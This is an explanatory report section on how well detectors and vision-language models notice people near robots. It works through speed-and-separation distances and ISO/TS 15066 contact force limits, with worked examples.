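The best figures on which people go undetected come from research on self-driving cars. In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran eight detectors on street images and found that, on average, they missed 44% of children and 24% of adults. The more accurate detectors missed far fewer people overall, but the relative gap between children and adults was larger. For example, Cascade R-CNN missed 27% of children and 5% of adults. These figures cover only people at least 50 pixels tall with little or nothing in front of them, so they exclude the hardest cases.

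The detectors probably missed children more often than adults because children take up fewer pixels, and the people they missed tended to be small in the image. A child in a kitchen is usually much closer than one on a road and fills more of the picture, so the gap could be smaller there, but it may not disappear.

Poor light made detection worse for everyone. At night the average miss rate rose from 19% to 38% for adults and from 41% to 63% for children, although the night figure for children is based on only about 70 children. The detectors also missed women slightly more often than men at night (37% versus 33%), but there was almost no difference by day. Warehouses and homes are usually better lit than streets at night, but a robot working in a dark hallway or the back of a lorry may face similar conditions.

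Partly hidden people are a particular concern indoors, where kitchen counters, tables and stacks of boxes hide their knees and ankles. Khoshkdahan and colleagues compared detection rates when each of 17 points on the body was hidden or visible, and found that hidden knees and ankles reduced detection more than a hidden head or upper body. The detectors were also more likely to miss people seen from the side and people whose legs were straight and close together, which usually means that they were standing still. A warehouse worker standing sideways at a packing table may have all of these disadvantages.

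Neither of these road studies measured how well detectors find people who are lying down or crouching. Such people are rare in street images, but a robot in a home may encounter children on the floor and adults who have fallen. Detectors trained mainly on upright pedestrians would probably do worse on them, though how much worse would have to be measured.

There is more material on people who use mobility aids, but it doesn't settle how often detectors miss them. For *PMMA*, Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau (2026) filmed volunteers outdoors with wheelchairs, canes and walkers, and compared seven detectors on the images. Their ranking can help someone choose a detector, but it doesn't establish whether a wheelchair user is at greater risk than someone on foot. An older indoor collection contains over 17,000 images of people with and without mobility aids, according to *Thermal Detection of People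 with Mobility Restrictions for Barrier Reduction* (2025). The images come from hospitals and similar controlled settings, which are closer to a robot's workplace than a street is.

### Can a vision-language model act as a lookout?

A developer might try to avoid these problems by asking a general vision-language model whether the robot is about to hit someone. *Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human–Robot Collaboration* (Wang, Xu and Huang, 2026) introduces TouchSafeBench to test whether such models can tell. The benchmark has 2,940 simulated episodes in 49 indoor scenes, in which a robot follows a walking person or rearranges objects alongside one. The simulator records every contact, so the correct answers don't depend on human judgment.

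In the first of the two tasks, the model receives images from three moments and classifies the situation as safe, a collision with the surroundings or a collision with the person. In the second, it judges whether either kind of collision is imminent. In the cases where the robot was going to hit a person, contact came 0.17 to 0.67 seconds after the last image, so even a correct warning could come too late for a robot that is still carrying out an action chunk.

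Wang and colleagues scored the answers with macro-F1, a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms and gives the three possible answers equal weight. Random guessing would score about 33%. The best model on the first task was OpenAI's GPT-5.5, with 56%, and the best on the second was Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, with 51%. A human expert scored 74% and 75% with all four camera views, but 58% and 60% with only the cameras on the robot's arm and the person's head, so the limited camera views caused much of the difficulty. Both companies have since released stronger models, which may do better.

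On average, the models recognised only 39% of collisions with a person and 21% of collisions with walls and furniture. They predicted 57% of collisions with people, but also raised many false alarms. With the same two cameras, GPT-5.5 predicted a collision in 77% of the cases where the robot and the person came close without touching. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, which Google trained for robotics, raised fewer false alarms but was no more accurate overall.

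The models' written explanations often sounded sensible. In one case, a wall filled the view from the robot's gripper camera. The model described the wall correctly but concluded that the robot was safe because its body was behind the camera, although the robot was touching the wall. In other cases, the models counted contact only if they detected visible damage or overlap, which these cameras could hardly ever show. In still others, they classified any person close to the camera as a collision, even when the person was standing outside the robot's path.

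The common problem is that a scene description omits the position of the robot's body relative to everything else. Wang and colleagues tried adding depth images, in which each pixel represents a distance, but this didn't reliably help. To use depth images, a model would have to combine the distances with the robot's shape and the camera's position on it.

A smaller test on real recordings suggests that the errors come from misjudged distances rather than faulty reasoning. GPT-5.5 judged whether a wheeled robot was within a metre of a person wearing a head-mounted camera. It was right 52% of the time, no better than chance. Its answers matched its own distance estimates in 49 of 50 cases, but those estimates were only weakly related to the true distances. In 6 of the 20 images in which the robot was more than 2 metres away, GPT-5.5 estimated the distance at less than 1 metre.

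### Successful runs with collisions

Tests of robots that follow spoken or written directions through a building can miss such failures because they generally measure only whether the robot reaches its destination. In *Successful but Unsafe* (2026), Pham, Luong and Le introduced VLN-SAFE, a benchmark that also counts collisions on the way. They tested six published navigation systems, two of them VLAs, in 1,839 simulated runs each. Depending on the system, 39% to 57% of successful runs included at least one collision. OmniNav, a VLA, reached its destination most often but also had the highest share of successful runs with collisions.

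These are collisions with walls, furniture and other fixed parts of the building. The simulation contains no people, and it counts a collision whenever an obstacle cuts a step short, even if the robot would have touched it only lightly. The results therefore don't measure how often a robot would hit people. But they do show that a robot can complete its tasks despite many collisions, so a high success rate in a home or warehouse would be weak evidence of safety.

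Nobody noticed, partly because the simulator normally lets a robot slide along an obstacle after hitting it. When Pham and colleagues switched sliding off, OmniNav's success rate fell from 68% to 31%.

They also tested whether a policy's own outputs could warn of a collision, for instance by showing that it was less sure of its next move. They measured how often each signal rated a moment shortly before a collision as riskier than a moment with no collision ahead, which would happen half the time by chance. The policies' outputs rated the pre-collision moment as riskier 30% to 67% of the time, depending on the system and the signal. A simple calculation of the free space ahead, based on depth cameras, did so 76% to 83% of the time. The robot's sensor data thus contained warnings that the policy's outputs did not reliably reflect, although the network's internal activity might still have contained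 them.

### Two misses a day

Suppose a robot in a busy warehouse meets people 200 times a day and detects them in 99% of those encounters. It will miss two people a day on average, or about 730 a year. Most of them will be out of its path or will step aside, so there will be fewer injuries than misses. But a fleet of 500 such robots would miss 1,000 people a day, and some would be within reach of a moving arm.

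A camera takes many pictures during each encounter, but how much this protects a person depends on whether the detector's misses are independent. If they are, a detector that misses a person in 1% of pictures will miss the same person in five pictures in a row only once in 10 billion encounters. At 200 encounters a day, that is once in about 137,000 years.

But the misses aren't independent, because someone crouching behind a carton is still there a tenth of a second later. Suppose that in one encounter out of 100 the person is hard to detect, and the detector misses them in 90% of pictures. In the other 99 encounters, it misses the person in only 0.1% of pictures. The average is still 1% per picture, but the detector would miss the same person in five pictures in a row in about 0.01 × 0.9⁵, or 0.6%, of encounters. The robot would still miss more than one person a day, compared with two if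 it used a single picture.

Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern when they asked GPT-5.5 the same questions three times and took the majority answer. On the first task, the majority answer was right 44% of the time, compared with an average of 45% for single answers. On the second, taking the majority made almost no difference. The three answers agreed on more than 80% of the clips, so repetition mostly reproduced the same mistakes. Asking again about the same images differs somewhat from taking new ones, but consecutive video frames often differ very little. In the navigation tests without sliding, StreamVLN, the other VLA, averaged about 200 blocked steps per run, many of them repeated attempts to walk into the same obstacle.

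Extra pictures help more when they come from a different angle or when the person moves into the open. They also take time to collect. At ten pictures a second, five more take half a second, and someone walking at 1.5 metres a second can come 75 centimetres closer in that time.

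## How far from a person must a robot stay?

The longer a robot takes to react to someone, the more room it needs. Under speed and separation monitoring (SSM), the robot may keep moving only while the gap between it and every person is large enough for it to stop before they could collide. The smallest such gap is the protective separation distance. If someone comes closer than that, the robot must stop, or slow down enough that a shorter distance is sufficient.

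The rule covers only contact with a moving robot. A person can still walk into a stopped robot, which is usually harmless unless the robot is holding something sharp or hot.

### The formula

The usual formula comes from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification on robots that share a workspace with people. The 2025 revision of ISO 10218 has since absorbed it, as Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026) describe in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*. The distance is a sum of six terms:

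S = Sh + Sr + Ss + C + Zd + Zr

- Sh is how far the person can travel towards the robot before it has stopped. It equals the person's speed multiplied by the sum of the robot's reaction time and its stopping time.
- Sr is how far the robot travels during its reaction time, which runs from the moment the person could first be detected to the moment the robot starts to brake.
- Ss is the robot's braking distance.
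- C is how far a hand or another part of the body can reach past the sensor's boundary before the sensor registers it.
- Zd is the possible error in the measured position of the person.
- Zr is the possible error in the robot's own position.

If nothing measures the person's speed, engineers assume the person is walking straight towards the robot at 1.6 metres a second, a brisk pace. At distances below half a metre, they assume 2.0 metres a second, because people can reach out faster than they can walk. Neither figure covers someone who is running.

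The reach term C depends on the type of sensor. A hand can pass some way between the beams of a light curtain before it breaks one. ISO 13855, the standard for positioning such devices, sets C at 8(d − 14) millimetres, where d is the thickness in millimetres of the thinnest object the curtain reliably detects. If d is 30, C adds 128 millimetres to the required distance.

### A worked example

Suppose a robot moves towards a person at 1.0 metre a second. It reacts in 0.1 seconds, then takes 0.3 seconds and 0.15 metres to stop, and the last three terms add up to 0.2 metres. The person can walk 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) = 0.64 metres in that time, and the robot covers 0.1 metres before it starts to brake. The protective separation distance is

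0.64 + 0.10 + 0.15 + 0.20 = 1.09 metres.

The person's own walking accounts for more than half of this distance, so slowing the robot helps less than one might expect. At half the speed, with equally hard braking, the robot would still need to stay 0.69 metres away.

Using measurements from a real KUKA arm, Svarny, Tesar and colleagues calculated a similar distance of 1.17 metres in *Safe physical HRI* (2019), with the same speed and reaction time but a stopping time of 0.43 seconds. They then added some centimetres for the size of each body part, because their camera software located only points such as the nose and the wrist.

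Much shorter distances are possible in theory. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (Escaida Navarro, Mühlbacher-Karrer and colleagues, 2021), a survey of sensors mounted on the robot's own surface, gives the example of a UR10e arm that reacts in 4 milliseconds and stops within 100 milliseconds and 5 centimetres. The arm must stay 0.236 metres from a person, plus terms that depend on the sensor. But the example gives the arm a top speed of 5 metres a second, and an arm that slows evenly from that speed in 100 milliseconds travels 25 centimetres, so the 0.236-metre distance can only hold for much slower movements.

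Now suppose that a large vision-language model has to detect the person. This can take up to 1.4 seconds, the delay in a humanoid control system presented by Mahmoud, Sam and colleagues (2025) in *SafeHumanoid*. With everything else unchanged, the person can walk 2.72 metres and the robot travels 1.4 metres before braking. The total is

2.72 + 1.40 + 0.15 + 0.20 = 4.47 metres.

Each additional second of reaction time adds 2.6 metres to the distance this robot must keep, because the robot and the person together cover that distance in a second. If the required distance is the same in all directions, the area that must be free of people grows from less than 4 square metres to more than 60.

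The calculated distance is only as accurate as the measurements used, and the measured values can change after the robot enters service. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence*, give an example in which the required distance grows from 1.90 to 2.86 metres as braking, reaction time and sensing all get worse, so keeping to the original distance would leave a person almost a metre too close.

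### What the sensors detect, and how fast

In *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) used a light curtain to guard the open side of a small cell in which a Unitree G1 humanoid moved cubes. A light curtain is about the fastest device available, and theirs responded in 11 milliseconds. The whole stop still took about 1.1 seconds in the worst case, because the robot needed up to a second to reach a balanced standstill. A person can walk 1.76 metres in that time, and a faster curtain would make almost no difference to that distance.

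A laser scanner sweeps a beam across a flat plane and measures the distance to whatever it hits. It typically responds in around a tenth of a second. Engineers usually define a protective field, where any large enough object stops the robot, and a larger warning field, where the robot slows down. The scanner only covers the plane of its beam. If it sweeps at shin height, it detects the legs of someone at a table but not how far they are leaning over the table.

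Three-dimensional sensors can cover the space above the floor. In *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance* (2023), Podgorelec, Uran and colleagues used a prototype 3D laser scanner to monitor an industrial arm. Each scan took 0.2 seconds, and processing took another 0.2 seconds. In their 12 documented tests, the arm moved at only 0.2 metres a second and always stopped before touching the person. But in three tests the remaining gap was smaller than the required distance. In one of these, the scanner had missed the person's outstretched hands, and in another it had detected them too late. At the arm's top speed of 2 metres a second, their formula would require a distance of about 3 metres.

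A depth camera takes about 30 pictures a second, with a distance for each pixel. Software that only checks whether anything has entered a given volume can work quickly, and some safety-rated products do this. Recognising that the object is a person takes longer. Certified systems that track people in real time have started to reach the market since a standard for them was published in 2022, according to Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026) in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*.

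Sensors on the robot's surface are useful when a person is within about half a metre, because at that distance the person's and robot's bodies increasingly block the camera's view. Capacitive sensors, which measure how nearby objects disturb an electric field, respond strongly to people because human bodies conduct electricity. But Escaida Navarro and colleagues put the range of such proximity sensors at about 50 centimetres, less than half of what the robot in the worked example needs. These sensors could therefore enforce separation only for an arm that moves slowly or stops almost at once.

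### Four learned detectors at an engine block

A learned detector can distinguish people from other objects, so a robot needn't slow down for every passing trolley. Bricher and Müller (*Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods*, 2025) tested four kinds of network with a depth camera to find out whether this advantage outweighs the extra computing time. One drew a box around the person, one traced the person's outline, one located the joints, and one outlined each part of the body separately.

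They triggered the system with a flashing bulb and timed how long the robot took to slow to its reduced speed. They then compared the networks' position estimates with those of a motion-capture system that tracked markers on a volunteer's body. For each network, the table gives the longest delay they observed, the distance a person walks in that time, and the largest position error they estimated in any of the three directions.

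| Type of network | Longest delay | Person's travel | Largest position error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint positions | 305 ms | 0.49 m | 206 mm |
| Box around the person | 370 ms | 0.59 m | 767 mm |
| Outline of the person | 559 ms | 0.89 m | 416 mm |
| Outline of each body part | 812 ms | 1.30 m | 151 mm |

The network with the smallest error was also the slowest. The largest errors are probably overestimates, because the software reported the closest point on the body, which often had no marker on it. Errors also grew with distance. The camera was reliable up to about 4 metres, but at 6 metres the depth error for some body parts exceeded half a metre. Slow detection increases the distance a robot must keep, and a robot that needs 4.5 metres must find people at a range where it locates them less accurately, so the allowance for that error, Zd, has to grow too.

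In the main experiment, a robot tightened three screws on an engine block while a person worked on the same block. When the person came too close, the robot slowed instead of stopping. Its reduced speed was between 5 and 20 centimetres a second, depending on the nearest body part, so that any contact would stay within force limits. A cycle took 22.8 seconds with the body-part network, 27.0 with a laser scanner, and 35.1 when the robot ran slowly all the time. The network saved 15% over the scanner even though it had the longest delay of the four setups.

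But the distances in this experiment were probably too short. Bricher and Müller left out the braking distance because the robot was not meant to stop, although it still had to brake from 1.6 metres a second. They also counted only 5 millimetres for the robot's travel during the reaction time, based on the 3 milliseconds needed to read its joint positions. The formula requires the whole reaction time of 812 milliseconds, in which a robot heading for the person at full speed could cover up to another 1.3 metres. With that distance included, the robot would have had to slow down earlier and more often, and some of the saving would have disappeared.

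The paper describes the system as an uncertified feasibility study and reports testing it with one person on one task. A safety function has to be designed for the worst case, and a delay measured over five minutes may not be the longest that can occur.

A more basic problem with using a learned detector in this formula is that none of the six terms allows for a missed person. Zd allows for error in the position of a person the detector has found, but at least one of the networks failed to detect anyone in certain poses. In *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe the underlying conflict between AI perception, which is probabilistic, and industrial standards, which require deterministic behaviour. A larger separation distance gives the detector more time to find the person, but it offers no protection if every attempt fails.

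### If the policy has to do the stopping

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is usually faster than a general vision-language model, but the robot's reaction time also includes the time it spends finishing movements already planned. In the earlier example, each action chunk has 25 steps and lasts half a second, and computation takes 80 milliseconds. If a person steps into view just after the camera takes a picture, the robot can't adjust its movements in response for 0.58 seconds.

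Developers can shorten the wait by using less of each chunk. *ω-0* (2026), a model for humanoids, generates 25 actions in 0.14 seconds, and the robot carries out only eight before it takes a new image. Other developers accept the delay and restrict where the robot works. In *ZeroWBC* (2026), the delay from image to movement was almost 400 milliseconds, which the developers considered too long for continuous visual correction. Their humanoid generates a whole movement and then follows it without taking another image, in scenes where little else moves. If a person walks in, the robot can't react until the movement ends.

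Calls to a model on a remote server can take even longer. In *GIVE* (2026), a query to Google's Gemini took about 4.65 seconds. The robot used the query to interpret a gesture and sent it only once per phase of the task, but a developer who used the same connection to detect people would face a similar delay.

For the robot in the worked example, with only the reaction time changed, the distances are:

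| What has to react before the robot brakes | Reaction time | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Fast sensor and safety controller | 0.1 s | 1.1 m |
| 3D laser prototype of Podgorelec and colleagues | 0.4 s | 1.9 m |
| VLA that first carries out 25 steps | 0.58 s | 2.3 m |
| Vision-language model, as in Mahmoud and colleagues | 1.4 s | 4.5 m |
| Model on a remote server, as in *GIVE* | 4.65 s | 12.9 m |

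The VLA's distance also depends on the policy responding to the person, which its training doesn't guarantee. A separate safety function avoids both problems. It can brake the robot in the middle of an action chunk, so the distance depends only on how fast the sensor, safety controller and brakes are, not on the policy's speed.

### When the robot moves around and nobody knows its next motion

Separate sensing removes the policy's delay from the calculation, but where the robot will go is still uncertain. Podgorelec and colleagues avoided this uncertainty by running the program in advance and recording the arm's position every 8 milliseconds, so their monitor could look up where the arm would be by the next scan. In one of the 12 tests, this made the robot slow down early enough to keep the required distance. No such recording exists for a VLA. A monitor could read the joint targets in the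 current chunk, but these cover about a second at most, and a new chunk may replace them before the robot has stopped.

Engineers therefore have to assume that the robot could head towards the nearest person at any moment, at the highest speed it can reach. The extra distance this requires depends heavily on the reaction time. If they knew that the robot in the worked example would not move towards the person, they could leave out its own travel and braking distance, and the required distance would fall from 1.09 metres to 0.84. With a slower detector and a reaction time of 1.4 seconds, it would fall from 4.47 metres to 2.92.

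If a monitor tracks only the robot's base, the distance must also allow for the arm being fully extended towards the person. Svarny and colleagues added 0.8 metres for this, which brought the distance from the base of their arm to 1.97 metres. For a mobile robot, engineers also have to include the gripper and anything it may be holding. A broom can extend the robot's reach by a metre, and a robot run by a VLA may well pick one up without anyone having planned for it.

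If the mobile robot's base can drive at 1.0 metre a second while its arm extends at the same speed, the two speeds add up to 2.0 metres a second. With 0.15 metres of braking distance each for the base and the arm, and the other figures from the worked example, the gap between the person and the nearest part of the robot must be at least 1.34 metres. If the gap is measured from the base instead, assuming the arm is extended to its full 0.8 metres, it must be at least 1.89 metres. Tracking every part of the robot therefore saves space, but the sensors have to locate the person relative to a moving arm, which may block their view.

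Fixed protective devices are also less useful when the robot moves around. Ding and colleagues point out that their humanoid could walk towards the light curtain while a person approached from the other side, so the relevant speed was the robot's plus the person's. They limited the robot's speed and the points it could walk to, which works in a cell of 3 by 1.5 metres. A robot that works throughout a building has to carry its sensors with it, and the formula is valid only if those sensors detect people before they come within the required distance, which may be impossible at a blind corner.

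The most practical way to reduce these distances is to restrict what the robot can do, regardless of the policy's commands. If a safety function enforces a speed limit below the motors' maximum, engineers may use that limit in the calculation. A safety function could also keep the arm folded while the base is driving. Both measures also limit what the robot can accomplish.

### What the distance costs in output

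The formula can be turned around to calculate how fast a robot may approach a person at a given distance, as Faroni, Beschi and Pedrocchi (2022) do in *Safety-aware time-optimal motion planning with uncertain human state estimation*. If T is the reaction time, a the robot's deceleration, v the person's speed and C a single margin for all the uncertainties, the limit at distance S is

√(v² + (aT)² + 2a(S − C)) − aT − v.

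Parma and colleagues used a reaction time of 0.15 seconds, a deceleration of 2.5 metres per second squared and a margin of 0.25 metres. With these values, the robot may approach at 1.4 metres a second when the person is 2 metres away and at just under 0.6 when the person is 1 metre away, and it must stop at about half a metre. A movement planned at 1 metre a second would take about 1.8 times as long if the person stayed a metre away throughout. A longer path can therefore be quicker than a short one that passes close to someone, and Faroni and colleagues reduced task times by planning such detours.

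A robot can get much less done when people stay close. Parma and colleagues simulated a pick-and-place task with recorded movements of a real person, and the standard speed limit slowed the robot to 15% of its planned speed on average. It completed 41 rounds in just over four hours, compared with 994 when its controller could also swerve around the person. However, the swerving robot often strayed far from its planned path, and the recorded person couldn't step aside as a colleague might.

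Keeping robots away from people slows work less in an ordinary factory, and much of the delay comes from passers-by who don't work with the robot. Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells*, used cameras to record where people walked around two working robot cells. A large protective field allows a robot to move fast, but the robot has to stop and restart each time someone enters the field. A smaller field causes fewer stops but requires a lower speed or harder braking. In one cell, they found that the field could shrink from 1.744 to 1.435 metres and still meet the separation requirement. Productivity rose by 9% on average across the two cells. The cameras only supplied data for choosing the field size, and a laser scanner continued to protect people.

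This kind of adjustment works because the robot's task and the traffic around it change little between shifts. A general-purpose robot that takes on new tasks in new places would need either frequent new measurements or a field sized for the worst case. In a survey of German companies that install robots, cited by Bajrami and colleagues, 75% of respondents said that safety standards already limit the performance of collaborative robots.

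Slow detection makes all of this much worse. In the worked example, a person who walks straight past the robot, almost touching it, spends about 1.4 seconds within 1.1 metres of it, the distance required with the fast detector, and 5.6 seconds within 4.5 metres, the distance required with the slow one. If 100 people an hour did this, the robot would stand still for about 2 minutes of each hour with the fast detector and 9 with the slow one, not counting restarts. Many people who would have stayed outside the smaller circle would also enter the larger one.

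A robot with a slow detector can't satisfy the formula within 2.44 metres of a person, however slowly it moves. The person can walk 2.24 metres in the 1.4 seconds before the detector responds, and the allowance for reach and position errors adds 0.2 metres. In a kitchen 3 metres across, the robot would have to stand still almost all the time that anyone was in the room.

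## How hard may a robot touch a person?

Power and force limiting (PFL) keeps any contact gentle, so engineers can let a robot work much closer to people than the separation formula allows. If the limits always apply, they protect even a person the cameras missed or one who reaches in halfway through an action chunk.

A robot must move more slowly to limit how hard it can hit a person. How much more slowly depends on which part of the body it might hit and what it is carrying. When a vision-language-action model (VLA) controls the robot, engineers know neither in advance.

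### Where the limits come from

Most engineers take their limits from a table in ISO/TS 15066, the 2016 specification that also contains the separation formula. The same table appears in *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), a guide from DGUV, the umbrella organisation of Germany's statutory accident insurers. The table gives a maximum force and a maximum pressure for each part of the body, and a robot fails if it exceeds either. The pressure limit protects against edges and corners, which can hurt even with little force behind them. The force limit matters for broad or padded surfaces, which may feel soft on the skin but still overload the tissue underneath or knock the person over.

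The pressure limits come from University of Mainz tests reported in *Kollaborierende Roboter* (Muttray, Melia and colleagues, 2014). The researchers pressed a probe against 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults aged 18 to 66, steadily increasing the force until it hurt. Sensitivity varied widely, according to DGUV's *Experimental assessment of pain thresholds in major parts of the human body*. At the chewing muscle, half the participants felt pain at 15 newtons (N) or less, roughly the weight of a 1.5-kilogram bag. The most sensitive tenth felt it at 9 N or less, and the least sensitive tenth only at 26 N or more.

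The pressure limit is the third quartile of the measured pain thresholds, so three-quarters of the participants began to feel pain at or below it. The tests caused only 16 small bruises in 12,047 measurements. But each measurement stopped at the participant's own threshold, so the tests don't show what the full limit would do to more sensitive people.

The force limits have a weaker basis. DGUV took them from a review of 180 publications and tied them to the onset of minor injury, so a push within the limit can still hurt. Fraunhofer IFF (2019), a German research institute that has run its own tests on volunteers, described most of the limits in ISO/TS 15066 as provisional and said it had enough data to replace them. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026) of the University of Twente note in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, a critical review of the method, that the 2025 revision of ISO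 10218 still kept the old limits. According to Hartmann and colleagues, force limiting is now a formal requirement, but the table of limits is in an annex that is only informative.

### Clamping and blows

The limits depend on the type of contact. In quasi-static contact, the robot presses or clamps a body part that can't move away. In transient contact, it hits a body part that can recoil, and the contact lasts less than half a second. People can tolerate more force briefly than continuously, so the limits for transient contact are twice as high. For the chest, they are 140 N for quasi-static contact and 280 N for transient contact.

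The limits are not doubled for the head. The table gives 130 N for the skull and forehead and 65 N for the face. Despite these limits, DGUV's guide requires engineers to lay out the workplace so that the robot can't touch anyone's head, even in foreseeable misuse. If they can't fully rule out such contact, they have to make it as rare as possible and measure it, and the robot must never touch the eyes or larynx.

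Svarny and colleagues interpreted ISO/TS 15066 as forbidding any moving contact with the head, so they made their robot stop whenever a camera detected someone's head within 60 centimetres. Their force limiting therefore depended on detection to protect the head. At a workbench, an engineer can avoid this dependence by keeping the arm low, but that is much harder with a mobile robot because people kneel, bend down and sit on the floor.

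### From force to speed

A robot can't measure the force of a collision before it happens, so engineers convert the force limit into a speed limit. They treat the body part as a spring with stiffness k. Compressing a spring by a distance x takes a force F = kx and stores an energy

U = ½kx² = F²/2k.

The maximum force therefore determines how much energy the tissue may absorb.

Now suppose that a robot with effective mass m_R, moving at speed v, hits a body part with effective mass m_H. The effective mass is the mass that takes part in the collision, which differs from the mass on a scale. The robot slows down, the body part speeds up, and the tissue compresses until both move at the same speed. At that moment the force is at its peak. Momentum is conserved, so their common speed is m_R·v/(m_R + m_H), and the kinetic energy has fallen by

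½μv², where μ = m_R·m_H/(m_R + m_H).

The quantity μ is called the reduced mass. The missing energy is in the compressed tissue, so it must not exceed F²/2k. Solving for the speed gives

v = F/√(μk).

For the chest, the model in ISO/TS 15066 uses a stiffness of 25 N per millimetre and an effective mass of 40 kilograms, as Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi (2023) set out in *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction Through Variable Impedance Control Based on ISO/TS 15066*. The specification estimates the robot's effective mass as half the mass of its moving parts plus its load, which comes to 15 kilograms for an empty-handed arm with 30 kilograms of moving parts. The reduced mass is then 10.9 kilograms, and

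U = 280²/(2 × 25,000) = 1.57 joules

v = 280/√(10.9 × 25,000) = 0.54 metres a second.

A litre of water has about this much energy after falling 16 centimetres.

Someone with their back to a wall can't recoil. Zanella and colleagues recommend treating such a person as infinitely heavy, so that μ equals the robot's own effective mass, and using the lower force limit for clamping. For the same 15-kilogram robot, the two calculations give these speeds:

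| Part of the body | Force limit for a blow | Speed limit if free to recoil | Speed limit if pinned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand | 280 N | 1.35 m/s | 0.13 m/s |
| Lower arm | 320 N | 1.20 m/s | 0.21 m/s |
| Abdomen | 220 N | 0.67 m/s | 0.28 m/s |
| Chest | 280 N | 0.54 m/s | 0.23 m/s |
| Lower leg | 260 N | 0.30 m/s | 0.14 m/s |
| Face | 65 N | 0.13 m/s | 0.06 m/s |

When a body part is clamped and can't move away, ISO/TS 15066 lowers the force limit but keeps the ordinary body masses, as if the part could still recoil. For a hand, which has an effective mass of only 0.6 kilograms, this allows 0.67 metres a second, five times the speed in the last column. Zanella and colleagues conclude that the specification may underestimate the danger. The discrepancy is greatest for the neck, hands and arms. According to DGUV, clamped hands and lower arms usually determine the design of a workplace.

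A robot that doesn't detect people has to move as if anything it touches could be the most sensitive part of someone's body. Even if the 15-kilogram robot could never pin anyone, it would be limited to 13 centimetres a second and would take almost five seconds to move a plate 60 centimetres. For a lighter commercial arm, the Franka Emika Panda, Zanella and colleagues calculated similar limits of 15 centimetres a second for a face that can recoil and 10 for one that can't. If the arm could hit only the abdomen of someone free to move, the average limit would be 1.7 metres a second.

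Slowing down only near detected people avoids much of this loss. Svarny and colleagues' arm slowed to 0.42 metres a second when the camera detected a person nearby and otherwise moved at up to 1 metre a second. If the camera missed someone and the arm hit their chest at full speed, the formula gives a force of about 480 N, above the limit of 280 N.

### A box in the robot's hands

If the 15-kilogram robot picks up a 20-kilogram box, its effective mass rises to 35 kilograms and the speed limit for a free chest falls from 0.54 to 0.41 metres a second. The drop is small because a person who can recoil absorbs only part of the robot's energy. Under the formula, the limit is 0.28 metres a second even for an infinitely heavy robot. But a heavy robot hardly slows down on contact, so it would push the person along or knock them over, and the formula doesn't cover what happens after the first peak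 in force.

The speed limit falls from 0.23 to 0.15 metres a second if the person has a wall behind them. When a 100-kilogram wheeled robot drives into someone standing against the wall, its whole mass is moving, and the speed limit for contact with the chest is 0.09 metres a second.

Zanella and colleagues point out that the permitted speed is proportional to the contact area, so twice the area allows twice the speed. This is true only while pressure is the stricter limit. At the breastbone, the limits for a blow are 240 N per square centimetre and 280 N in total, so once the contact area exceeds about 1.2 square centimetres, the force limit takes over and a larger area no longer permits a higher speed. If a corner of the box touches the breastbone over a tenth of a square centimetre, the pressure limit allows only 24 N, and the loaded robot has to move at less than 4 centimetres a second.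 DGUV considers large, angular and heavy workpieces unsuitable for force limiting.

The formula also assumes that the robot is coasting, but its motors may still be pushing against a trapped person. Engineers therefore need a separate limit on motor force or torque. DGUV's guide normally calls for three safety functions, each at performance level d, to monitor force or torque, speed, and position.

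### How good is the formula?

The model reduces a jointed arm and a human body to two masses on a straight line. It cannot represent a robot that hits someone in two places, or a blow to the hand that twists the shoulder. Zanella and colleagues would like future models to include the skeleton and muscles. They also note that current standards offer little guidance on prolonged contact, such as when a person and a robot carry something together, where the harm may come from repeated strain instead of a collision.

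Their main practical criticism is that the specification uses the same effective mass for every pose, even though an outstretched arm is much harder to push back along its length than to swing sideways. Zanella and colleagues calculated the Panda's effective mass in many positions and 20 directions. Using these values instead of the constant raised the average speed limit by about 75% for the trunk, 40% for the face and 10% for the hands. A better model of the robot can therefore recover much of the lost speed without raising the force limits.

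Using a better model can also mean slowing the robot down, because in some poses the arm's effective mass is higher than the constant and the specification allows a dangerous speed. To use the more accurate value, the controller also has to know what the robot is holding and the direction of contact. If the robot hasn't detected a person, it doesn't know that direction and has to assume the worst one, so much of the extra speed the better model allows in other poses would be available only near people the robot has detected.

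Researchers also disagree about whether the formula's assumption about bouncing makes it too cautious. The specification assumes a fully inelastic collision, in which the robot and the body part don't spring apart. Benzi, Ferraguti and Secchi (2023), in *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint*, call this "highly conservative". Zanella and colleagues have the better argument, which is that the force peaks at maximum compression, before any rebound begins, so the limit is the same whether the bodies bounce or not.

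Zanella and colleagues accept pain as a cautious substitute for injury, because pain normally starts first and injury is harder to predict. A robot that may cause a little pain but no injury could move faster. However, the research on injury thresholds comes largely from car crashes, dummies and dead bodies, so it gives a fair idea of when a skull breaks but little idea of when a living person bruises. Energy alone is also a poor guide to injury, since a needle and a foam ball can deliver the same energy with very different results.

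### People the tests left out

That reasoning applies to people like those in the Mainz tests, who were healthy and of working age. DGUV says the results don't readily transfer to sick people. A home robot such as 1X's NEO would meet many people outside the tested group.

Engineers can't adapt the formula for a child just by entering a smaller body mass. If a child's chest had an effective mass of 10 kilograms instead of 40 and nothing else changed, the speed limit would rise from 0.54 to 0.72 metres a second, because a lighter body recoils more easily. Engineers would also need force limits and stiffness values for children, which the table doesn't include. Height matters too, because an arm moving just above a tabletop might hit an adult in the abdomen, where the limit for the 15-kilogram robot is 0.67 metres a second, but a small child in the face, where the limit is 0.13.

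For a frail adult, a fall after the contact may do much more harm than the contact itself. A push that makes a warehouse worker step back could make an older person fall and break a hip. Someone with nerve damage may also not feel the pain that would make another person pull away.

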